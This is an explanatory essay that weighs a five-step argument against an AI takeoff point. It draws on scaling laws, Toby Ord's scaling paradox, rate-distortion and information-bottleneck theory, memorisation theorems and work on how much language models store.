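# Does intelligence scale with a fixed exponent? Compression, discarded detail and the case for and against an AI takeoff point

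## What does the claim say?

An AI takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement and far surpass human ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, which could do the same. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use their systems to help write code and run experiments for the next generation.

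Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. A language model learns by guessing the next word in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the parameters in response to the errors. The model's average prediction error is called its loss, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular pattern as developers use more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). Researchers describe this pattern with formulas called scaling laws, which also show steeply diminishing returns. Some sceptics of takeoff argue that if returns diminish in the same way for every learner, whatever its design, then perhaps no system ever reaches a level at which its progress runs away.

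Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A finite system cannot keep all of its experience, so it compresses.
2. Compression discards locally irrelevant detail, meaning information that does not change the predictions or choices the system currently has to make.
3. The world sets the trade between detail kept and performance gained, so every intelligent system faces the same exponent.
4. More scale and better design therefore change only the constants of growth.
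5. So capability has no point at which it takes off.

This five-step chain is a reconstruction from separate essays, papers and forum threads. Nobody appears to have published all five steps together, and people who accept one step often reject another, as Ord does.

The first step is the easiest to grant, so it may add little to the argument. *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes four readings of "intelligence is compression": that the two are identical, that enough compression guarantees intelligence, that anything intelligent must compress, and that any finite representation counts as compression. The essay rejects the thesis on all four readings. The chain needs only the third, that intelligent systems must compress. But if "compress" covers every finite representation, step 1 is true even of a shopping list and implies nothing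 about the speed of progress. Step 1 has some content if it refers to lossy compression, in which a system stores a shorter description and can recover the original only approximately. A digital photograph, for example, keeps the outline of a tree but loses the texture of the bark.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Poggio (2026) makes a similar claim in *Intelligence and its Fundamental Principles*: deep learning succeeds because it uses structural regularities in the world "that any intelligent system, biological or artificial, must exploit". This is a good reason to expect brains and machines to have something in common, but it doesn't establish that they share an exponent, since two systems can exploit the same regularity with very different efficiency. Step 3 holds only if intelligent systems form what physicists call a universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail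 but share the same exponents.

### Exponents and constants

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^a. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever the square's size. The power a is called the exponent, and the multiplier c is called the coefficient, or constant. On logarithmic axes, where equal steps represent multiplication by equal factors, a power law is a straight line. The exponent determines the line's slope and the coefficient determines its height, so a better coefficient shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

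Sorting a list by computer shows how much the difference can matter. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the history of sorting to argue that gains from better algorithms come early and then taper off. It cites the large improvement from bubble sort in 1956 to quicksort in 1959, and the small gains from later methods such as Timsort (2002). The example is better than the essay makes it, because quicksort changed how the work scales. The work in bubble sort grows as the square of the list's length, while the work in quicksort typically grows as the length times its logarithm. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion operations against twenty million, a gap that no amount of tidying up bubble sort would have closed. Later methods could not improve the scaling again in this way, since mathematicians have proved that no method that works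 by comparing items can scale better than length times logarithm.

So a better design did once change how sorting scales, but after that the nature of the problem prevented any further improvement in scaling. Steps 3 and 4 amount to the claim that intelligence is already at the point sorting reached with quicksort. There is a proof of this limit for sorting, but the claim about intelligence needs some other kind of evidence.

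In AI the relevant power law connects loss with compute. Part of the loss is irreducible: text is partly unpredictable, and no model, however large, can foresee which of several equally natural words a writer will choose. What remains above that floor is the reducible loss. If C stands for compute and E for the irreducible loss, then

total loss = E + c·C^(−a).

The minus sign appears because loss falls as compute rises, and a larger a means a faster fall.

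*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports that early measurements across vision, language and audio gave exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 (ignoring the minus sign). That spread is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of step 3. A defender can answer that language and vision are different parts of the world and may set different exponents, and that the claim concerns different learners facing the same task, which is the version worth testing.

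Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also point out that any argument from loss to intelligence must show that lower loss brings greater ability. They call the bare claim that loss falls as a power of compute the weak scaling hypothesis, and they find it testable but uninteresting without that link. Many researchers think the link holds, because to predict text it has never seen, a model must replace memorised examples with compressed summaries of whatever produced the text. Sceptics of takeoff and enthusiasts for scaling thus start from much the same view of learning.

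Suppose that the exponent is 1/6, which lies inside the range just given, so that

reducible loss = c·C^(−1/6).

To halve the reducible loss by adding compute, a developer needs 2^6, or 64, times as much. A second halving takes another factor of 64, for a total of 4,096 times the original amount, and a third brings the total to 262,144 times. The law sets no limit on the number of halvings, but each one takes 64 times as much compute as the last.

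Now suppose that researchers find a better training method that halves c without changing the exponent. The reducible loss is again half of what it was, at every level of compute. Since ½·c·C^(−1/6) equals c·(64C)^(−1/6), the new method lowers the loss exactly as much as 64 times the compute would. This is why people in the field speak of effective compute, which is the physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. We can record a better method either as a lower c or as more effective compute, but doing both would count the same gain twice.

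In the other direction, a large gain in efficiency lowers c only a little. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, effective compute triples and c falls by a factor of 3^(1/6), about 1.2, which is a reduction of about 17%. Halving c takes nearly four such gains in succession.

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Fall in c from a threefold efficiency gain |
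|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 31% |
| 1/6 | 64 times | 17% |
| 1/12 | 4,096 times | 9% |
| 1/20 | about a million times | 5% |

The table shows why the argument concentrates on the exponent. If the exponent rose from 1/6 to 1/3, each future halving would require 8 times the scale instead of 64, and the advantage would compound with each one. The table also shows that some of the wording in step 4 is loose. More scale moves a system further along an existing curve without changing c, while better design lowers the curve. The substantive claim is that neither changes a.

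### Ord's scaling paradox

The clearest published form of step 4 is an earlier essay by Ord, *The Scaling Paradox*, from January 2025. Its puzzle is that AI had improved astonishingly through sheer scale, while the scaling laws behind the boom describe very poor returns. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much compute as before. Each step brought a visible improvement, but Ord remarks that in any other walk of life people would expect one after multiplying their resources by 70. (With an exponent of 1/6, a factor of 70 would just about halve the reducible loss.)

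Ord argues that better algorithms do not remove the problem. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, that physical compute for leading models grew about fourfold a year while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these made effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. But he says the better algorithms only lowered the constant in front and did not improve the scaling itself. He compares this with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, where computer scientists would not be impressed by research that only kept reducing the constant.

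His "constant" multiplies the compute needed to reach a given level of quality, so a threefold efficiency gain cuts that constant by two thirds. The c in the worked example multiplies the loss, so the same gain cuts c by only 17%. Both figures describe the same improvement, and a reader who confuses them will greatly overestimate or underestimate algorithmic progress.

Ord's best-known number comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 study in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to the loss of language models. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, or 1/20. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, and doubling the accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The published graph matches this, with the loss falling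 from 6 to 3 as compute rises by a factor of a million. The corresponding powers for data and parameters are about 11 and 13. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord said that developers did halve the error by using a million times as much compute, that another halving would take another factor of a million, and that the one after that is probably "game over".

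Ord's figure of a million is much larger than 64 mainly because it refers to the total loss, including the irreducible part, while 64 refers only to the reducible loss. In the worked example, a 1% rise in compute lowers the reducible loss by about a sixth of a per cent. The irreducible loss stays the same, so the total falls by a smaller percentage. The apparent exponent of the total loss is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the total that is still reducible. If that share is 30%, an exponent of 1/6 appears as 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.05, which is Ord's 1/20.

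The arithmetic shows that one curve can yield both figures, but it is no substitute for fitting the 2020 data again. The reducible share of the loss shrinks as models improve, so the total loss should not follow a perfect power law. Ord notices that the loss curve in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and he reads this as even worse scaling. A floor under the loss would bend the curve the same way without changing the exponent of the part above it.

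The choice also affects what to expect from more compute. If the total loss is 3 and the irreducible part is 2, no amount of compute will bring the total down to 1.5. But if the exponent is 1/6, a million times the compute would cut the reducible part from 1 to 0.1. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how loss translates into ability.

Ord qualifies his argument by noting that the inefficiency of present systems may be a sign that other approaches scale much better. The human mind reaches general intelligence without reading an entire internet, and someone may find an architecture with far stronger returns and run it on existing data centres. That would cause a sudden jump in capability and refute step 4. The comparison with people is weaker support than it first seems, because it shows only that a learner can reach one level of ability with less data than a language model needs.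 Either a lower constant or a better exponent could explain that difference, and a single point on the curve is not enough to tell which.

Ord has put step 4 most clearly, but he doesn't draw the conclusion in step 5 either. He leaves room for a takeoff, because he thinks continued scaling might make AI systems capable enough to improve their successors, which would raise capabilities by some amount before the process tops out. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response on LessWrong, puts his view more bluntly, reporting that he predicts a wall fairly soon unless AI starts to speed up AI research or developers find a new way to scale.

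### What a takeoff point would be

A scaling law relates loss to compute and doesn't include time. Takeoff concerns change over time, and discussing it requires distinguishing two kinds of growth that people casually call "explosive".

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate and so has a constant doubling time. If A is some measure of capability, its rate of increase is k·A, where k is a constant. The sudden bend that people often see in a graph of such growth, after a long flat stretch, is an effect of the axes rather than a turning point. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a ten-year graph, it appears to lift off around year seven, when it is at an eighth of its final height. On a twenty-year graph, it appears to lift off around year seventeen, and year seven is in the flat part. The second ten years of the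 curve have the same shape as the first, with every value multiplied by 1,024. On a logarithmic axis, the whole curve is a straight line.

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the standard way to produce it, in which capability A grows at a rate of k·A^p, with p greater than 1, so that doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Under this equation, capability therefore becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit will intervene first, but the curve may still describe a great deal of growth before then.

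The power p in this equation describes how the speed of improvement depends on the capability already reached. It has no direct connection with the exponent a in the scaling law, which describes how loss depends on compute. People who say that "the exponent is fixed" have normally measured a, but whether growth is hyperbolic depends on p.

A takeoff point is a level of capability beyond which progress feeds itself and becomes markedly faster than before. A pure exponential has no takeoff point because its doubling time is constant, which makes it a straight line on a logarithmic axis. At a takeoff point, that line would get steeper. Growth doesn't have to become infinite, or even hyperbolic. If the doubling time dropped from a year to a month once AI systems could do most AI research, and then stayed at a month, that would still be a takeoff point.

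Several other arguments against takeoff are easily mistaken for the five-step chain. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that everything that grows exponentially meets a limit, as bacteria do at the edge of their dish. It predicts that AI will meet limits of compute, data and experiment at about the level of a brilliant human who could remember everything people have written. A power law for reducible loss has no such ceiling; improvement continues indefinitely, but each further gain takes more resources. Growth can also be very fast before it levels off, so the argument depends on where the ceiling is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for this in its equations with a damping term that starts small and dominates only when capability is high.

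*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls recalcitrance, a system's resistance to being improved. A system that reasons perfectly from its data still cannot run faster than its hardware allows, and it cannot intelligently revise the assumptions it held before seeing any data. To improve further, it needs more hardware or more data from outside. This is a serious limit on a machine cut off from both, but it limits an AI developer much less because developers buy hardware and data.

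A more recent, related argument comes from physics. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) derives a speed limit for learning from the fact that learning in finite time is irreversible and produces entropy. This limit counts against instantaneous or arbitrarily explosive growth, but the paper acknowledges that it does not exclude rapid improvement. The paper presents the point about intelligence as a conceptual implication and gives no concrete bound for any actual system.

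*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* presents step 5 in its proper form, as an inference from scaling laws. The post considers how much extra compute a model could obtain because its loss is lower. If that is too little to achieve the next reduction in loss, then scaling up existing models will probably not produce a rapid takeoff by itself. The post adds that scaling might still push a model across some threshold at which a stronger kind of self-improvement begins. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) disputes this too, arguing that the scaling laws undermine any appeal to a critical threshold. The paper converts the historical growth of training compute into a predicted fall in loss, and finds no break or acceleration in the record up to November 2025 like those that autonomous self-improvement would cause.

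A smooth relation between loss and compute is poor evidence on that question, however recent the data. In the worked example, with an exponent of 1/6, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the estimates Ord cites, the reducible loss keeps halving about every twenty months. This is steady exponential progress with no special point. If AI systems then take over enough of the research and engineering that the same twelvefold growth takes three months, the reducible loss halves every five months. Every model still lies on the original curve, with the same exponent. To get from step 4 to step 5, a sceptic must also show that effective compute cannot start growing faster as AI improves, and no measurement of a scaling exponent can show that.

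## Must an intelligent system compress its experience and discard detail?

The first two steps of the argument are that a finite system has to compress its experience and that it does so by discarding locally irrelevant detail. The case for compression starts from the fact that a memory of n bits has only 2^n possible states. If a system could have had more than 2^n different histories, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. It then retains nothing that distinguishes those histories, and it will behave identically after either one.

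A language model's training text can be far larger than the model itself. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 GB. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), or about 7 TB of text, which is over 200 times the size of the model. The true ratio is probably higher, because 7 TB allows less than four bits per token, and only very good compression could make the text that small.

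The counting argument implies a loss only when experience contains more information than the memory can hold. A long but repetitive history might fit into a small memory with nothing missing. The argument also doesn't determine which distinctions are lost. We wouldn't call a camera intelligent for keeping only every hundredth frame, though it would discard as much detail as the argument requires.

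### The price of detail

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the mid-twentieth century, describes the best possible trade-off between memory and accuracy. The rate, R, is the average number of bits a system stores for each item of experience. The distortion, D, is the average error, by whatever measure we choose, when the system reconstructs the item. For every rate, there is a lowest distortion that any encoding method can achieve.

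The standard example is a Gaussian source, meaning a stream of independent values that follow a bell curve with variance σ². If we measure error by the square of the difference, then

D = σ²·2^(−2R).

Suppose a weather station records temperatures that vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so σ² is 100. If the station stores nothing, the best estimate of any reading is the average, and the typical error is 10 degrees. Each bit stored per reading cuts the squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error.

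| Bits stored per reading | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 degrees |
| 1 | 25 | 5 degrees |
| 2 | 6.25 | 2.5 degrees |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.6 degrees |
| 8 | 0.0015 | 0.04 degrees |

No finite number of bits brings the error to zero, because an exact temperature has endlessly many decimal places. Any system that records continuous quantities therefore loses something, however large its memory. But the loss can be trivial, since eight bits are enough for four hundredths of a degree. (The formula is also an exponential in R rather than a power law, so the exponent of a scaling law needs some further explanation.)

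The theory takes the measure of error as given, but that measure determines which details are relevant and therefore which ones the best encoding keeps. Squared error treats a two-degree error the same at any temperature, while a farmer worried about frost cares a great deal about the difference between −1 and 1 and hardly at all about the difference between 20 and 22.

### Prediction and lossless compression

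People who equate intelligence with compression usually start from prediction. Shannon showed that the most efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. A word that a model gives a probability of one half therefore takes one bit, and a word it gives a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The model's loss, measured in bits, is the average code length per word, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a shorter file. Arithmetic coding, a standard method for turning probabilities into a file of nearly the ideal length, makes a language model into a compression program.

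Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, developed an idealized version of this idea in the 1960s. His predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and weights each one by 2^(−length), with length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. If some program generates the data, the predictor's total expected error stays finite however long the data continue. Nobody can run this predictor, because no general method can determine what every possible program will output, but it makes precise the idea that the best predictions come from the shortest descriptions.

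Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested the connection on real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It reduced image patches to about 43% of their raw size and speech recordings to about 16%. PNG, which was designed for images, reduced the patches to about 59%, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, reduced the recordings to about 30%. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the model had to be sent with the data, a single gigabyte would take far less space uncompressed.

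The link between prediction and compression concerns lossless compression, in which the decoder recovers the original data exactly. Solomonoff's predictor even needs a complete record of the past, because it checks each program against everything observed so far. The link is good evidence that a learner must find regularities, but it gives no reason to think that a learner must discard detail, because that would be lossy compression.

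### What makes a detail irrelevant

Statisticians have an exact definition of detail that can safely be discarded. Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads. The full record takes 1,000 bits, while the number of heads takes about ten. Once we know that number, the order of the tosses gives us no more information about the coin. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that predicts the quantity of interest as well as the full data would. The most compact such summary is a minimal sufficient statistic. Locally irrelevant detail is whatever the data contain beyond a minimal sufficient statistic for the predictions the system currently has to make. Choices can require even less information than predictions, since someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above some threshold.

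The coin is an unusually simple case. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, notes that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, and that this led to an approximate version called the information bottleneck. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a generalisation of rate-distortion theory. The method derives its measure of error from the statistical relation between the data and some target, so nobody has to specify that measure by hand.

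Let X be the data, Y the target and T the compressed representation, which the system computes from X alone. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The method chooses T to make the following quantity as small as possible:

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The objective penalizes the compression term, I(X;T), which measures how much T retains about the data, and rewards the relevance term, I(T;Y), which measures how much T reveals about the target. One bit of relevant information offsets β bits of memory. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains that a small β favours compression over prediction, and that raising β increases both terms.

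For example, let X be a card from a shuffled pack of 32, which carries five bits, and let Y be its colour, red or black, which carries one. If T records the whole card, the total is 5 − β. If T records only the colour, the total is always lower, at 1 − β. If T records nothing, the total is 0. So for any β above 1, recording only the colour is the best of the three options. The other four bits of the card are irrelevant in the exact sense that they carry no information about Y.

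John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given a more physical reason why detail becomes irrelevant. His "telephone theorem", posted on LessWrong in 2021 and named after the whispering game, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can never increase from one link to the next, so it eventually levels off. Wentworth argues that any information that survives over a long distance must be carried by quantities that each link passes on essentially perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' positions, so imperfect knowledge of where they started soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy and the number of molecules remain useful because collisions conserve them.

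This is probably the best argument for the second step, because it does not depend on the learner. If the world erases most detail over distance and time, very different learners should keep similar summaries of faraway events. But the theorem describes a limit without fixing how far away it is, and it allows some fine detail to survive indefinitely. For example, cells copy DNA letter by letter down the generations, and a change to a single letter of one gene can cause sickle-cell disease. A system that summarised the genome by its average composition would lose that detail.

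### When discarded detail turns out to matter

The card example also shows the most obvious weakness of the second step. If a later question concerns the rank, a player who recorded only the colour can't work it out, because processing a representation cannot add information about the original. The four discarded bits were irrelevant to only one question, and a system that has to be intelligent in general can't know in advance all the questions it will face.

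In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved the stronger result that, on some tasks, even a learner that knows exactly what kind of question is coming must store detail irrelevant to the answer. In their main construction, each example is a string of d binary digits from one of many clusters. A cluster fixes the digits at a small random set of positions, and coin flips determine the remaining digits in each example. The learner sees examples labelled by cluster, then has to name the cluster of a new string. There are about as many clusters as examples, so many clusters appear only once in the training data.

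A single example does not reveal which positions are fixed in its cluster. With strings of 10,000 digits and 1,000 clusters, the construction requires roughly 350 fixed positions in each cluster. A new string agrees with the stored example of its own cluster at all 350 fixed positions and, by chance, at half of the rest, or about 5,175 positions in all. It agrees with an example from any other cluster at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50. That difference is enough to pick the right cluster out of 1,000 more often than not, but it is spread thinly across the whole string. If the learner had kept only 1,000 of the digits, the expected advantage would shrink to about 17 matches, against random variation of about 16, and the learner could no longer reliably tell the right cluster from the other 999.

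The theorem shows that no method of compression does much better than the crude one of keeping a random tenth of the digits. For n examples of d digits, any learner with close to the lowest possible error must store an amount of information proportional to n times d, the size of the training data. Brown and colleagues measure this information as I(X; M | P), which is how much an observer who already knows P, the true rule for every cluster, could learn about the training data X from the model M. The measure therefore counts only peculiarities of the sample and excludes everything useful that the model has learned about the clusters. The result applies to every learning algorithm, not just neural networks.

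A learner that knew the fixed positions would need to store only twenty of them for each cluster, because an unrelated string matches twenty given digits only about once in a million. Storing twenty positions and their digits takes about 300 bits, compared with 10,000 for the whole example.

A second task in the paper is closer to language modelling. Each cluster has its own random reference string, and the training example is a noisy copy of the beginning of that string. The learner must predict the digit that follows a beginning of a different length. Because that digit can be anywhere in the string, a nearly optimal learner has to keep almost the entire lone example, including its errors. In an experiment with the cluster task, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers and neural networks on synthetic data, then tried to reconstruct the lone examples just by querying the trained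 systems. They recovered more than 97% of the digits on average.

The proofs assume that the clusters are independent of one another, which is a considerable simplification for language or images, as the authors acknowledge. More importantly, the learner needs to memorise because it has only one example from a cluster. With ten examples, a random position agrees across all of them only once in 512 times, so the learner can find the fixed positions with few mistakes and forget the rest. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the necessary memorisation falls as examples are added. In the task with fixed digits, each extra example from a cluster divides it by about four. In a comparable task where the clusters are bell-shaped clouds of points, it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples,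 so ten examples still require about a tenth as much as one. In that task, more data is the only way to memorise less without losing accuracy.

Whether real data supply enough examples depends on how much of the data belongs to rare kinds. Vitaly Feldman, an author of both papers on memorisation, argued in 2020 that natural data have a long tail: a large share of what a learner will meet belongs to kinds that are individually rare. In the simplest case, with 1,000 equally common clusters and 1,000 training examples, about 368 clusters will appear exactly once, so about 37% of future questions will concern a cluster that the learner has seen once. A learner that ignored one-off examples as noise would do much worse on those questions. Some one-off examples are worthless because their kind is so rare that it will never come up again, but the learner can't tell these from examples of kinds that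 will, so it has to memorise both. Collecting more data adds examples of the rare kinds already seen but also brings in new rare kinds.

Large language models keep such details. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, including personal addresses and web links. This fits the theory, in which a learner keeps a detail because it cannot yet determine whether the detail matters, but it doesn't prove that the model needed what it kept.

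A system whose memory is too small will still discard detail, whether or not it can tell what is relevant, and will then make more mistakes than a system with more memory. The theorems therefore don't refute the first step, but they weaken the second, because discarding "locally irrelevant" detail leads to more mistakes on these tasks.

### What happens inside neural networks

Researchers also dispute whether neural networks learn by discarding information. Naftali Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv claimed in 2017 that they do. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), the pair tracked the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden layers of a small network during training. The layers first gained information about both the input and the target, then lost information about the input, apparently discarding detail they did not need.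 Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv believed this compression phase was why deep networks generalise well to new examples.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the pattern came mostly from the network's activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. The original network used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. As training makes the weights larger, many neurons' outputs move close to −1 or 1. The original researchers had grouped outputs into bins to get a finite measure of information, so the measured information drops as more outputs fall into the same bin. With ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged, Saxe and colleagues saw no compression phase.

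*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes further results from this work that are hard to reconcile with the original claim. Two networks showed the same lack of compression but generalised very differently, and another compressed its inputs but generalised badly. So compression does not seem to be a simple cause of generalisation.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated information with a finer method and found compression even without tanh-type activation functions. The amount varied a lot with the network's random starting point, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks with low-precision numbers, where information can be calculated exactly instead of estimated.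 Tanh networks compressed only in their last hidden layer, and the hidden layers of ReLU networks did not compress at all. Networks with many neurons in each layer lost no information even at low precision.

Saxe and colleagues, who are critics of the second step, also produced the finding most favourable to it. In an updated version of their paper, they gave networks inputs that were partly relevant to the task and partly irrelevant. The hidden layers suppressed the irrelevant part while learning the task, rather than in a later phase. But the layers' total information about the input could keep rising throughout, so a network can suppress what it doesn't need without compressing its representation overall.

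Compression also has theoretical support. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control the error on new examples. The five-step argument needs something close to the stronger claim that it is the only way. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) reported that large language models approach the best compression that the bottleneck theory allows for predicting text, and that how close a model comes helps to predict its benchmark results. This is the most direct evidence that systems in use today behave roughly as the second step requires, but it is a correlation across models and concerns only one objective, predicting the next stretch of text.

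### How much language models remember

How much of its training data a network stores in its parameters is a separate question from how its hidden layers handle an input, and the measurements are cleaner. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern, so any success in predicting them must come from memory. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the information stored rose and then stopped at a level proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so a model's capacity is much smaller than its size on disk.

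If the same figure holds for the model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is about 3.6 GB, or about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. It could therefore store at most a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to replace those memories with general patterns. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

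Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found small models that generalised with memory to spare, which counts against the first step, the idea that a shortage of memory forces a learner to understand. They trained networks to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime number p as hours do on a clock. Each network saw half of all possible problems. For p = 113, memorising the answers would take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network with about 55,000 parameters should have room for all of them. Yet networks somewhat larger than the estimated size learned the general rule without memorising the answers first. Only considerably larger networks memorised the answers and then learned the rule later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

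Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorising the data. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks memorise much faster but are not much faster at finding the rule, so beyond a certain size memorising takes less time. The size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset. The tasks are tiny and the rule is perfectly regular, so the result may not carry over to language. But it does show that a learner can compress because the rule is easier to find, even when it has enough memory to store the data.

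The capacity per parameter also varies with the architecture, the kind of material and the length of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits, with the lower end coming from tests of factual knowledge. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures about 2 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a finished model, and treats this as a lower bound. These estimates all confirm that capacity is finite, as the counting argument requires.

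### Keeping everything and compressing later

So far, "memory" has meant the system's own parameters, but a person can also keep a diary, and a language model can search a database. The 7 TB of text in Morris and colleagues' example would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If storage is that cheap, why should an intelligent system discard anything?

External storage removes one of the worst features of the second step, which is having to decide what is relevant before the question arrives. When astronomers recognised the first quasar in 1963, they traced its brightness back to the 1880s on photographic plates at Harvard. The people who took those plates did not know what a quasar was, and if they had kept only what seemed relevant at the time, the record would have been lost.

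Even with external storage, a system needs computation to use the record. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2.4 × 10^23 operations to read all 15 trillion tokens before answering a question. Training the model took about six operations per parameter per token, so a single answer would take a third as much computation as the entire training run. In practice the system has to search for a few relevant passages and read only those. The search relies on an index, a lossy summary that describes each passage by a few keywords or a short list of numbers. A detail may therefore stay in the archive for years without influencing anything, because nothing in the index points to it.

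The system thus compresses its records when it uses them rather than when it stores them. This is an improvement because at the time of use it has the question and can return to the original if its first summary is inadequate. But limited computation, rather than limited memory, still forces it to act on only a small part of what it has recorded.

### Structure for a learner with limited computation

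Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the definition of information. They describe a dataset X in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, and the second is the data themselves, encoded with the help of those probabilities. The program must finish within a time limit T. Among all the programs that do, P* is the one that makes the total description shortest:

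total description = |P*| + E[log2 1/P*(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program in bits, |P*|. It measures the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The remaining term, the expected length of the encoded data, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that still looks random to such a learner. Television static has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other. A repeating string also has very little. An encrypted message looks like static to a learner that lacks the key and can't search through all possible keys, even though a short program produced it.

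Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models reached the best possible predictions almost at once and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly over a long period as they picked up more structure. The three rules are equally simple to write down, but they differ greatly in how much a model can learn from them.

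The results for natural data seem at first to support the second step. For a training budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, more than 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random, mostly the unpredictable values of individual pixels. Text contained the most structure, followed by chess games, but structure was a tiny fraction of the information in every case. A learner with this budget could ignore nearly all the detail in its experience, because it could not use that detail.

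The line between structure and noise depends on the computing budget, so a larger system can find structure in some of what a small one rightly treats as noise. Finzi and colleagues argue from standard assumptions about training that, as computation grows, learners typically extract more structure from the same data and less of it looks random. The change can also be abrupt. In another test with rule 54, models with modest computation learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts about the shapes that move across the row. Past a certain budget, a model that calculated the intermediate steps one by one did better, and the length of the best program suddenly fell. Finzi and colleagues consider this uncommon and expect learners to keep finding more structure in natural data as realistic budgets grow.

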